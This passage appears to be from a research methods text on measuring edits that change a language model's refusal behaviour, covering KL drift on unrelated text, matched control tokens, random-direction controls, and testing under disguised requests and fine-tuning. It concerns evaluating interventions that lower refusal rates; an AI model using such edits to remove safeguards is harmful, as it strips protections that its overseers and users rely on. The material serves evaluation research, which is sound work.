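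The next measurement is drift on text unrelated to refusal. At each position, the researcher can compare the model's probabilities before the edit, P, with those after it, P′:

drift = Σₜ P(t) log( P(t) / P′(t) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when nothing has changed. An average over ordinary text can hide large changes at individual positions. Adding 2 to the logit of "Sorry" causes a drift of only about 0.0004 nats where the word had a probability of 0.01%, but 0.47 nats where it had 30%. The test should therefore include letters of apology and dialogue, and report the worst positions as well as the average. Benchmark accuracy is also useful, but a model can keep choosing the right answers while its probabilities change considerably.

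Control tokens show whether the edit mainly affects refusal words or shifts much of the vocabulary. Weng and colleagues matched their control words to the refusal words in row length, but control tokens should also be about as common as the refusal words and as likely to begin a reply. The researcher should report how the control tokens' odds change relative to those of the refusal words. Gemma 4's result with J-Anchor shows why the edit itself also needs a control, such as a random direction of the same length applied to the same prompts.

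Researchers should repeat the measurements under conditions not used to build or tune the edit, such as other languages, longer conversations, higher sampling temperatures, disguised requests and further fine-tuning. They should also report the model's refusal rates before the edit, because the same edit can lower refusal by 5 points on requests the model almost always refuses and by 24 points on borderline requests.
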